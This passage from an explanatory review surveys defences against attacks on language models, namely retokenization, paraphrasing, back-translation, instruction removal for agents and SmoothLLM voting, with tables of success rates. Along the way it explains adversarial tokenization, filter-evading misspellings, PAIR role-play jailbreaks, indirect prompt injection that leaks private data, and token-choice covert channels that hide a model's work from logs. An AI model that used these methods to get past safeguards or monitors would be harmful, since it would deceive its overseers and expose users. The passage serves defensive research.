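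The other defence uses BPE-dropout to move text away from its canonical tokenization. BPE-dropout skips each merge at random with a chosen probability. Researchers first used it to make translation models more robust. At 0% the tokenizer works normally, and at 100% it splits everything into single bytes. If it skipped the third rule in the example above, "chat" would become [c, h, at]. Breaking up the tokens of an adversarial suffix may stop the suffix from working. The defence is useful only if the model can still understand text split this way and refuse harmful requests in it.

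### Understanding survives better than refusal

Models understand unfamiliar tokenizations surprisingly well. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Zheng, Liu and colleagues tested three models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the text of the questions at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept.

| Model | Random tokenization | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
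| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that scored higher on normal text also kept more of their performance when the tokenization changed. In some tasks, models did worse with the canonical tokenization. Llama 3.1 normally groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes [100, 000, 0]. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

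This tolerance develops during training. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo 2 through its initial training on general text. The effect of tokenization on the model's internal state shrank in the early and middle layers but grew in the final one. Zheng and colleagues found that models with only this initial training often understood an oddly divided prompt but replied in garbled English, such as "I aam glade tio hear". Their replies became fluent after developers trained them to follow instructions. This is probably because models treat the odd tokens as misspellings, which a model trained only to continue text will imitate. The tolerance also varies by language, according to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026).

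Changing how a string is tokenized has uneven effects that benchmark averages hide. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) split one token at a time in twenty sentences and measured how this changed the probability that OLMo 2 would continue with a set text. The median split lowered that probability by about 10%, but 39% of the 526 splits raised it, and the worst cut it by a factor of more than 50. A defender who breaks tokens at random will therefore do almost no harm to most prompts but severely harm a few.

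Safety training carries over less well. Geh and colleagues tested small versions of three models with harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. They left the text of each request unchanged and searched for a tokenization that made a compliant answer more likely. An automated grader scored each response from 0 to 1 for how fully it answered the request.

| Model | Canonical tokenization | With an adversarial suffix | Adversarial tokenization |
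|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The scores are low even in the last column, so the typical response was still a refusal or of little use. But changing only the tokens did about as well as an adversarial suffix on Gemma 2 and much better on the other two models. The same tokenizations also weakened the filter LlamaGuard, which missed 3% of the requests in canonical form and 16% in adversarial form. For ShieldGemma, another filter, the share missed rose from 53% to 63%.

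Geh and colleagues suggest that this happens because initial training covers so much text that knowledge of a word's meaning spreads to its other tokenizations, while safety training comes later and uses far less data. Wolf and colleagues found evidence for part of this explanation by training simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, one to detect a prompt's topic and one to detect whether the model should refuse it. Adversarial tokenization harmed the topic signal no more than random tokenization with the same number of extra tokens did, but it suppressed the refusal signal. When the researchers added a refusal signal, the model refused again.

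Models can usually still read a request with an unusual tokenization, so if they don't refuse it, they are more likely to give a harmful answer than with the Base64 requests in Maddula's tests, which models mostly failed to understand.

### Who can choose the tokens

The attacker must control the tokens themselves. A person who types into a chat window or sends a string to a company's model supplies only text, which the company's tokenizer converts into the canonical tokens. Geh and colleagues acknowledge that such a service is not vulnerable. Their search also requires the model's output probabilities, which many companies withhold.

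Anyone who runs an open-weight model can feed it any tokens they like, but they can also remove its refusals by further training, which makes such attacks unnecessary, as Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) observe in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*.

The main risk is in systems that accept tokens from untrusted sources. Some services let customers send token numbers, which can be useful for fine-tuning, and one program may pass tokens directly to another. Geh and colleagues simulated an attacker who intercepts an honest user's request and appends tokens that encode an instruction to be offensive. Using adversarial instead of canonical tokens raised the average success rate from 6% to 77% on one model, from 37% to 75% on another and from 24% to 48% on the third. Re-encoding the complete prompt before it reached the model would have brought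 the success rates back down to the lower figures.

### Random tokenization against adversarial suffixes

In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested BPE-dropout against 20-token adversarial suffixes that they had optimized on Vicuna 7B and Guanaco 7B. They also tried the suffixes on Falcon 7B, which has a different vocabulary. A dropout rate of 40% worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

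| Model | Suffix, normal tokens | Suffix, 40% dropout | No suffix, normal tokens | No suffix, 40% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco 7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon 7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

The defence weakened the attack on Vicuna and Guanaco, but about half of the attempts still succeeded. By comparison, paraphrasing the prompt cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna to 5%. Falcon complied with most harmful requests even without a suffix, so its results offer little evidence about the defence.

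The last two columns point to a problem with the method. Vicuna complied with almost twice as many ordinary harmful requests when dropout broke up their tokens, and Guanaco's rate also rose with heavier dropout. This fits what Geh and colleagues found two years later. BPE-dropout disrupts the suffix, but it also puts the request in a form that safety training barely covered.

The broken text also takes up more tokens, which leaves less room in the model's context window and requires more computing. Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to ordinary instructions, fell from 54.4% to 47.6%, and Guanaco's fell from 53.2% to 48.9%. In one example with 80% dropout, Vicuna replied that it was not sure what the user was asking.

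Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, a suffix made of separate single characters, which leaves dropout little to break up. This suffix did much worse than the original on Vicuna and about the same on Guanaco. But they had optimized it without dropout, so an attacker who optimized with dropout in place might do better.

*ArtPrompt* (2024) gave even less reason for confidence. Jiang, Xu and colleagues tested 20% BPE-dropout as a defence against an attack that draws a sensitive word as a picture made of keyboard characters. They counted an attack as successful only if a grader gave the response the highest possible harmfulness score.

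| Model | No defence | 20% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 54% |
| Claude 2 | 52% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 56% |
| Gemini Pro | 76% | 86% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 32% |
| Average | 52% | 52% |

Retokenization helped on two models, made the attack more successful on three, and left the average unchanged. Llama 2 refused about a third of the prompts without it and none with it. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that the added spaces acted as a new font for the pictures. If so, the test changed the text as well as the tokens, and the results may reflect the extra spaces as much as the tokenization. The test probably had to change the text for four of the five models, because they were commercial services that normally take text as input.

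All these models date from 2023 or earlier. More recent work tries to correct the weakness through training, an idea Jain and colleagues had already raised. Wolf and colleagues trained models to treat a randomly divided prompt the same way as its canonical version. This made adversarial tokenization less successful in three model families, though the models lost some benchmark accuracy. The training data had to include harmful requests. On OLMo 2 7B, training with harmless prompts alone lowered the attack's success rate only from 40% to 31.5%. Only the version of the training that matched the model's internal state at the end of the prompt also protected all three models against adversarial suffixes.

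They randomized only the prompts and kept the models' outputs canonical. If developers also randomize the tokens that the model has to predict, the lowest possible training loss rises by H(T|X), the conditional entropy of the tokenization T given the text X, because the model cannot predict which tokenization was picked at random. If each word in a 100-word text independently has two equally likely tokenizations, the increase is 100 bits. Randomizing the prompt does not raise this minimum, because the model never has to predict the prompt's tokens.

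Training on randomized outputs also makes a model write non-canonical tokens more often. This could create a covert channel, since a receiver who can see the tokens could recover up to 100 bits from the example text. Re-encoding the output would remove the channel.

### When a filter and a model divide text differently

Someone who supplies only text cannot choose its tokens directly, but can change a word's spelling so that the tokenizer splits it differently. Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) used this in *TokenBreak* to get malicious text past filters. All the toxic-language filters they tested treated "idiot" as a single token. When they added an h to the front, the BPE filter's tokenizer split the word into [hid, iot]. After this and one similar change, the filter no longer flagged the sentence, although a person would still recognize the insult. The cause resembles one that Handley and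 colleagues found in network traffic, where a monitor and its target interpreted the same packets differently.

The result depends on the filter's tokenizer. BPE builds tokens by applying merge rules, while WordPiece takes the longest known piece from the left. With either method, an extra letter at the start can shift every boundary in the word. Unigram compares all the possible ways to divide the word and picks the most probable, which here is [h, idiot], so the insult remains a separate token.

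Schulz and colleagues tested nine filters with 1,000 malicious texts each. They added a defence to the six filters that used BPE or WordPiece. A Unigram tokenizer first divides the text, and a program then converts each piece into the filter's own tokens, splitting it further only if the filter's vocabulary lacks it. The table shows how often, with and without this defence, the attack hid a text that the filter had originally caught.

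| Filter's tokenizer | Prompt injection | Spam | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 11.9% → 0.2% | 78.9% → 29.7% | 76.1% → 22.9% |
| BPE | 2.1% → 0% | 4.3% → 4.1% | 25.3% → 18.9% |
| Unigram (no defence added) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The defence cut the attack's average success rate across the six filters from 33.1% to 12.6% without retraining. It works by giving the filter a non-canonical tokenization, such as [h, idiot] for "hidiot", which the BPE filter's own tokenizer would never produce. Ordinary re-encoding would not help, because the canonical tokenization of the misspelled word is [hid, iot].

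The zeros for Unigram do not show that it is safe in general, because the attack only adds letters to the front of words. Schulz and colleagues mention a different attack that targets Unigram filters, though it often produces text that the model cannot fully understand. The Unigram filter for prompt injection also caught only 35.6% of the unaltered texts, compared with 62.2% for the BPE filter, so a buyer who considered only the tokenizer could end up with a worse filter. The evidence that a language model still follows the altered text is limited to two prompts given to Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, which refused one of them in both forms.

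### What a re-encoded log can hide

Re-encoding protects a model's input, but it can mislead someone who studies the output. A model produces its answer one token at a time, with a separate pass through the network for each. If the system stores only the text, an analyst must re-encode it to examine the model's activations or count its steps. The result is the canonical tokenization, which may differ from the tokens the model produced.

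A two-layer toy model shows how retokenizing stored text could mislead an analyst. Its maker chose a size at which the model could learn to add three-digit numbers one digit at a time but not to produce the whole sum in one step. The model works with the digits in reverse order, so 57 + 68 = 125 becomes 750 + 860 = 521, and it writes 5, 2 and 1 as separate tokens. When the stored text goes through the tokenizer again, 521 becomes one token, and the full sequence shrinks from 13 tokens to 7. In the log, the model then appears to have found the answer in one step, which it is too small to do. An analyst looking for the intermediate steps would find one position instead of three.

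The maker trained the toy model to behave this way, so it does not show that a model would learn to hide its work without being taught. Informal checks on real models found that non-canonical tokens made up 0% to 5% of the output, depending on the context, and almost none of the English output. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) found that both commercial and open-weight models often produce the same string with different tokens, especially in languages other than English. The paper is about cost, because customers who pay by the token can receive different bills for identical answers, but the finding also means that a text-only log is an unreliable record of what a model did.

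Chatzi and colleagues propose "canonical generation", which prevents a model from writing non-canonical tokens. The log would then match the output, and the model could no longer pass information to itself through its choice of tokens while it reasons. The restriction might also remove useful working, as it would for the toy model, which can add only by writing separate digits. Storing the original token numbers alongside the text would preserve the record without changing how the model works, but the model could still pass information to itself through its choice of tokens.

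## Can rewriting a prompt disarm an attack on a model?

Retokenization splits the attacker's string into different tokens without changing its text. In paraphrasing, a second model restates the user's text in other words, and the main model receives only the restatement.

Paraphrasing easily breaks an adversarial suffix because the suffix depends on exact tokens and has no meaning to restate. Suppose a 20-token suffix works only if every token survives. A paraphraser that copies each token with probability 0.9, independently of the others, would reproduce the whole suffix about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Paraphrasing is less likely to stop an attack that works through its meaning, such as a harmful request wrapped in a story, because a good paraphraser will retell the story.

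### Paraphrasing against adversarial suffixes

Jain and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defence in 2023, alongside their work on BPE-dropout. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased each prompt in at most 100 tokens, choosing its words with some randomness. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Suffix | Suffix, paraphrased | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
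| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing brought attack success rates on Vicuna and Guanaco back to roughly what they were without an adversarial suffix. On Vicuna, it never turned a failed attack into a successful one. It could do little to protect Alpaca, which complied with nearly all harmful requests anyway. Alpaca's rate still fell slightly because GPT-3.5, the paraphraser, sometimes refused to rewrite a harmful prompt and returned an apology, which then became Alpaca's input. An attacker may therefore have to get past the paraphraser's safety training as well as the main model's.

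Paraphrasing prompts with GPT-3.5 made answers to ordinary requests worse. Performance on AlpacaEval fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suspected that part of the loss came from a few cases in which GPT-3.5 answered the instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues expected larger losses on prompts that include worked examples, and suggested paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags. A false alarm would then lower the quality of the answer, but the user would still get one.

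Jain and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the paraphraser. This attacker first finds a string that breaks the main model, then searches for a second string that makes the paraphraser output the first. With Llama 2 7B as the paraphraser, an existing search method found an input that made it return all ten tokens of an adversarial string. The search used the paraphraser's weights, and the researchers thought the attack would be much harder without access to the weights. They demonstrated the paraphrasing step on one example, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

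### Inferring the request from the answer

PAIR is an automated attack in which one language model keeps revising a harmful request, in ordinary language, until the target complies. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which PAIR cast GPT-3.5 as a criminal mastermind planning a heist and told it how to begin its reply. A paraphraser used as a defence changed "experienced criminal mastermind" to "accomplished criminal strategist" but kept the role, the heist and the instruction about the reply, and GPT-3.5 wrote the plan.

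Wang and colleagues proposed back-translation, which works from the model's answer:

1. The main model answers the user's prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a standard refusal.
2. Otherwise, a second model reads the answer and guesses what request led to it. If several requests are possible, it gives the most harmful one.
3. A program checks whether the guess fits the answer. If it does not, the user gets the original answer.
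4. The main model receives the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets the standard refusal. If it complies, the user gets the original answer from step 1.

In the heist example, the guess was "Steal from a high-value target", and GPT-3.5 refused it. The guess leaves out the story because the second model never receives the attacker's prompt. Back-translation uses the guess only as a test, so the main model still receives a harmless user's exact words.

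Wang and colleagues compared the two defences on 50 harmful requests. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. In the rows marked "aware", PAIR could query the system, including the defence, while it revised its prompts. PAP is a set of prompts that use persuasion.

| Attack | Model | No defence | Paraphrasing | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | Vicuna 13B | 92% | 16% | 2% |
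| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 22% | 12% |
| PAIR | Llama 2 13B | 36% | 10% | 2% |
| PAIR | Vicuna 13B | 92% | 20% | 6% |
| PAIR, aware | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 36% | 24% |
| PAIR, aware | Llama 2 13B | 36% | 46% | 6% |
| PAIR, aware | Vicuna 13B | 92% | 96% | 44% |
| PAP | GPT-3.5 | 92% | 62% | 30% |

Paraphrasing did better against PAIR than the heist example suggests, so even attacks in ordinary language can depend partly on their wording. Most of that protection disappeared once PAIR was given the defended system's responses. On Llama 2 and Vicuna, this adapted attack succeeded at least as often against paraphrasing as the original did against no defence. Back-translation held up better, although the adapted attack still succeeded on Vicuna 44% of the time. Except for PAP, which had a different grader, an attack counted as successful only if GPT-4 scored the response 10 out of 10 for harmfulness.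 A looser standard would give higher rates. All three target models date from 2023.

The check in step 3 uses the average log-probability that the main model gives to the first N tokens of its answer O, given the guessed request S′:

l = (1/N) Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁).

Wang and colleagues set the threshold at −2, which with natural logarithms is a typical probability of about 0.14 per token. The check protects harmless users from bad guesses. Vicuna's score for ordinary answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 6.80 to 6.11 without the check, but only to 6.34 with it. The defence stopped as many attacks with the check as without it. Paraphrasing lowered the score less on Vicuna, to 6.69, but slightly more on GPT-3.5. Back-translation raised the average response time on ordinary prompts from 42 to 87 seconds, or to 50 seconds if the main model wrote only the first 20 tokens of its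 reply to the guessed request.

The check also gives attackers an opening, because the user receives the original answer when the guess does not fit, as can happen if the second model cannot make sense of that answer. Wang and colleagues say their method may not handle ciphers, and they did not test attacks that use the model's internal probabilities to search against the whole system. The method also depends on the main model refusing the plain request, so it would do little for a model like Alpaca.

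### Rewriting what an agent reads

In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in the web pages, emails or files that an agent reads, like the hidden order to delete an inbox in the AWS example. The user is honest, and the attacker controls only the outside text. A planted instruction works through its meaning, so a faithful paraphrase of it is still an instruction.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 and found that plain paraphrasing gave little protection. The attacker put text in a calendar event to make the model reveal the user's passport number. Three automated attacks succeeded 97% to 100% of the time against the undefended model. Paraphrasing the event was "only marginally successful", even against attacks developed without paraphrasing in place.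 A warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private information worked much better. Paraphrasing probably did so little because two of the three attacks used natural language.

Shi and colleagues then let the attacks optimize against each defence. In 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence, the adaptive version did at least as well as the original. In the other eight it did worse, possibly because the defence gave the search confusing feedback without fixing the weakness.

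A rewriter can also be prompted to remove instructions. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *INFUSE* with agents that work through a command line. Before the agent read a file or a program's output, the agent's own model rewrote it as "neutral, factual information only". The researchers chose tasks on which attacks often succeeded and averaged the results over five models.

| Defence | Average attack success |
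|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Rewriting | 41.9% |
| Labels around outside text | 25.7% |
| Repeated instruction to follow only the user | 14.3% |

Rewriting was the weakest of these three defences, and attack success rose slightly on two models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 14B. The runs with and without a defence did not cover the same set of tasks, so rewriting may not have caused these small increases. Rewriting probably did poorly partly because the rewriter had to copy code, file paths and structured data exactly for the agent to use. An instruction placed in a code comment, as in one of the benchmark's examples, could therefore survive the rewrite. Using the agent's own model as the rewriter may also have hurt, since a model that mistakes planted text for a legitimate part of the task could make the same mistake while rewriting.

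### Deleting instructions instead of rewording them

Other defences try to remove only the dangerous part. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses a language model to find and delete injected text. *CommandSans* (2025) trains a small classifier to delete every instruction addressed to an AI, so it does not need to distinguish malicious instructions from benign ones.

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods with paraphrasing on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Each defence had 40 runs without an attack and 240 with one.

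| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% | 63.8% | 1.00× |
| Paraphrasing | 11.7% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 1.03× |
| PromptArmor | 9.2% | 72.5% | 62.1% | 1.67× |
| CommandSans | 8.8% | 72.5% | 58.8% | 2.85× |

Paraphrasing prevented four of the 32 successful attacks but lost nine of the 32 tasks that the agent could otherwise complete, a poor tradeoff even allowing for the small sample. The two deletion methods prevented more attacks and lost fewer tasks. Marking the boundaries of outside text and restricting the agent's tools did better still without rewriting anything, cutting attack success to 0.4% with 77.5% of tasks completed.

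*CommandSans* reports that its method "does not harm agent utility". In Chen and colleagues' test, utility was lower by three tasks out of 40, which could be chance. Their version also seems to have used a language model instead of the original's small classifier.

A more basic problem with deletion is that outside text often contains instructions the agent needs. A file may contain the steps for installing a program, or an error message may include the setting to change. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built a test around this problem by removing a necessary detail from each of 89 command-line tasks and putting it in a file or program output that the agent would probably read, next to an irrelevant instruction. In one task, the agent had to recover a damaged database. The useful note described the damage and gave the total number of records, while the irrelevant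 instruction was to save the computer's system version to a file.

*Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense* (Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SIC, which checks incoming text for instructions and rewrites, masks or removes any that could compromise the agent. It repeats this until the text is clean or it reaches a limit, and it stops the agent if instructions remain. When a separate study tested SIC on GPT-5.4 mini, the share of runs in which the agent followed an irrelevant instruction fell from 65% to 3%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 36% to 1%, because SIC removed a useful note along with the instruction. Two other models showed the same pattern.

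Mavali and colleagues designed every task to depend on such a note, so the loss would be smaller in work where the user supplies all the details. Even so, detecting that a sentence is an instruction isn't enough to determine whether the user would want the agent to follow it. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) filter sentences by their relevance to the task. Their system, SONAR, scores how sentences in the outside text relate to the user's request and to one another, then deletes those that are irrelevant to the task, along with related sentences nearby. They report attack success close to zero. An attacker who knew the user's task might still write an instruction that fits it.

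### Attacks without commands

Adaptive attackers can also avoid using instructions. A sentence like "Refunds for this order go to the account below" contains no command, but it can still redirect a payment. Walter and colleagues found that a strong attacker could succeed against SIC 15% of the time by describing a workflow without telling the agent to carry it out.

Chen and colleagues paired CommandSans with a checker that reviews the agent's proposed actions. No standard attack succeeded against this pair, but attacks tailored to it succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 44% when there was no defence. In a separate automated search against three combinations of defences, the attacking model often hid the attack's goal in ordinary-looking data, such as changed billing details or contact links. The search found at least one successful attack on each combination within five attempts per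 task.

When the attack is part of the content, such as a false account number, a rewriter that preserves factual details will preserve the attack too. A rewriter that removes all account numbers will make the agent useless for payments.

### How the rewriter itself can fail

A paraphraser can fail even when nobody is attacking the system. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given a paraphrasing prompt recommended in earlier research, consistently returned a stock sentence about the date of its training data. A new system prompt fixed the problem. A pipeline that did not inspect the paraphrases would have passed that sentence to the main model in place of every input, and attacks would have appeared to fail because the attacker's text never reached the model. Refusals by the paraphraser can have the same effect, so a low attack success rate means little unless the system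 also completes ordinary tasks.

Length limits can remove part of a request. The 100-token limit in Jain and colleagues' experiments was enough for a short instruction, but a long prompt with a dozen requirements would lose some of them.

Rewording also damages text that has to stay exact. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a user asked the agent to send the message "Congrats on being the most active user!" The paraphraser changed "Congrats" to "Congratulations", so the agent sent the wrong text to the right recipient and failed the task. A better design would leave the user's own request alone, since it is trusted. In a set of four defences that included paraphrasing, also giving the later stages the original request raised the share of completed tasks from 32.5% to 40%.

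A defence that protects the user's request can still damage strings in outside text that need to stay exact. Another task asked the agent to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. One defence added markers to show that the title came from outside, and CommandSans then deleted "Help" as an instruction, so the agent wrote only "me". In a third task, the markers changed the file number "3", and the agent tried to open a file that did not exist. Names, passwords and lines of code can be damaged in the same way.

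The most serious failure is a rewriter that follows instructions in the text it is supposed to clean. This can happen because the rewriter has to read the attacker's original words and, like the agent, is usually a language model that follows instructions. *ORBIT* (2026) describes a design that limits the harm, in which a model with no tools summarizes outside content and a second model, which has the tools, sees only the summary. An attacker who takes control of the first model cannot use it to send an email or delete a file, but can still make it write a misleading summary that the second model may act on. Stricter designs restrict what the first model can pass on. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes restricting it to parsed data, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes restricting it to a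 named variable that the second model can use without seeing its contents.

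## What is gained by altering the input at random and taking a vote?

A paraphraser gives the main model one rewritten version of a prompt, so the defence fails if that version preserves the attack. A more elaborate design makes several random versions, runs the model on each and takes the majority result, so one version that preserves the attack does not decide the outcome. Under some assumptions, researchers can also prove that a whole class of attacks will fail, including attacks nobody has tried. They call such a proof a certificate.

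### Randomized smoothing of images

The method comes from image recognition, where an attacker can often fool a classifier by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. If f is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier g outputs the label c that maximizes

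Pr[f(x + noise) = c],

where the noise is an independent draw for each pixel from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how large a change g can withstand. Suppose f gives noisy copies of an image the leading label with probability at least p₁ and any other label with probability at most p₂. Then g's output stays the same under every change to the image smaller than

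R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The certificate works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't shift far, however the attacker found the change. The probabilities p₁ and p₂ have to be estimated from hundreds or thousands of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

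This does not carry over directly to text. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a letter can only stay the same or become a different letter. The certificate also covers only small changes, and someone attacking a language model can make large ones. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that an adversarial suffix can be longer than the request it follows and still work, although any human reader would notice it. A classifier also picks from a fixed list of labels, while a language model writes free text, so a program must group differently worded answers before it can count them as votes.

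### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted the idea to language models after noticing that adversarial suffixes are fragile. Attacks that succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 fell below 1% when random characters replaced 10% of the suffix. SmoothLLM does not need to know where the suffix is, because it alters the whole prompt:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
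2. In each copy, change q% of the characters at random. The program can replace scattered characters, replace one continuous patch, or insert new characters.
3. Have the main model answer every copy.
4. Have a judge sort the answers into those that comply with a harmful request and those that do not.
5. Return a randomly chosen answer from the larger group.

The last step returns a harmful answer if most of the answers are harmful, which looks odd. It makes more sense with the judge that Robey and colleagues used for adversarial suffixes, a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This judge counts any answer without such a phrase as compliance, including a normal answer to a harmless question. The system therefore refuses if most copies lead to a refusal, and otherwise answers. A judge that could reliably recognize harmful content would make the copies unnecessary, since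 it could block a harmful answer to the original prompt.

Suffix attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on both models with more than six copies and scattered replacements. Robey and colleagues also compared SmoothLLM with a perplexity filter, which blocks prompts that a language model finds improbable. The table gives average attack success on Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with ten copies and 5% of the characters changed.

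| Defence | Adversarial suffix | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 53.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.5% | 35.8% |
| SmoothLLM | 0.8% | 21.3% |

The filter does as well as SmoothLLM against suffixes, without generating any extra answers. SmoothLLM does better against PAIR's ordinary-language attacks, but they still succeeded 47% of the time on Vicuna. Some of the paper's other headline results use the best combination of N and q from a sweep, so a defender who had to choose the settings in advance might do worse.

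Changing characters also makes ordinary questions harder to understand. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two answers per question, changing a 5% patch in each of 20 copies lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the scores fell from 33.8% and 33.1% to about 26%. OpenBookQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and the defence removed nearly all of the models' small advantage over guessing. Robey and colleagues nevertheless describe the defended and undefended results on this test as close.

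Heavier perturbation can raise the measured attack success rate. With 20% of the characters changed, the model sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. The list of refusal phrases did not cover this reply, so the judge counted it as a successful attack.

Robey and colleagues propose a variant that they say restores normal performance on an instruction-following test. It returns the model's answer to the original, unaltered prompt whenever the vote comes out safe. Taken literally, this rule would undo the defence, because the vote comes out safe when the random changes have broken the attack, and the original prompt still contains the attack. Yet they report success rates of at most 2% for suffix attacks on this variant, so the published description probably omits or misstates a step.

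### What the vote adds

Let α be the probability that one altered copy defeats the attack. If the copies are independent and N is odd, the majority defeats the attack with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

where the sum runs over every t greater than N/2 and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. For five copies and α = 0.8, the terms for three, four and five successes are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to 0.94.

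| Chance that one copy defeats the attack | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Voting amplifies the more likely result, so adding copies helps the defender if the random changes usually break the attack and helps the attacker if they usually don't. SmoothLLM counts a tie as safe, which favours the defender when the number of copies is even. If each copy has an 80% chance of breaking the attack, two copies defeat it 96% of the time, slightly more often than five. Robey and colleagues found that two copies with 10% of the characters replaced cut the success rate of suffix attacks from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2.

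The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so it can mislead when α is an average over many. Suppose half of a set of attacks always fail on an altered copy and the other half fail 60% of the time. The average α is 0.8, but a majority vote over 11 copies stops only 88% of the attacks, because voting helps little against the second half. If α were 0.8 for every attack, the vote would stop 99%.

An attacker can also send the same prompt again and get a new set of random changes. A defence that stops an attack 94% of the time has about a 70% chance of letting it through at least once in 20 attempts. At 99% (98.8% before rounding), the chance is about 21%. The system could derive its random choices from the prompt, so that the same prompt always gets the same result, but the attacker could add a space to get a new set of changes.

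### Assuming that an attack is fragile

Robey and colleagues turned the fragility of suffixes into a certificate. They call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and succeeds otherwise. For a prompt of m characters that ends in a suffix of s characters, with M characters replaced at random, the chance that one copy defeats the attack is

α = Σ [C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)] × D(i),

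where the sum runs over every i from k to the smaller of M and s. The part in square brackets is the probability that exactly i of the M replacements fall in the suffix. D(i) is the probability that at least k of those i replacements differ from the original character, since a random replacement can be the same character by chance. The original paper has C(M, i) in place of C(s, i), which is an error. The voting formula then gives the probability that the whole defence works, with ties counted as safe.

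The prompts in the Llama 2 experiments averaged 168 characters, of which 96 were the suffix. If k = 5 and the defence replaces 5% of the characters, M is 8 and α is only about 0.51, so a vote of ten copies stops the attack about 66% of the time. At 10%, M is 16 and α is about 0.99, so the vote almost always succeeds. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on k, which the defender has to measure or guess.

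Real suffixes do not have a sharp threshold. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that attack success declines smoothly as more characters change. For scattered replacements on Llama 2, the success rate after k changes was close to

0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This curve levels off at 1.3% instead of reaching zero, which contradicts the k-unstable assumption. A weaker assumption replaces it, in which a suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. The lower bound on α is then (1 − ε) times the probability that at least k changes fall in the suffix.

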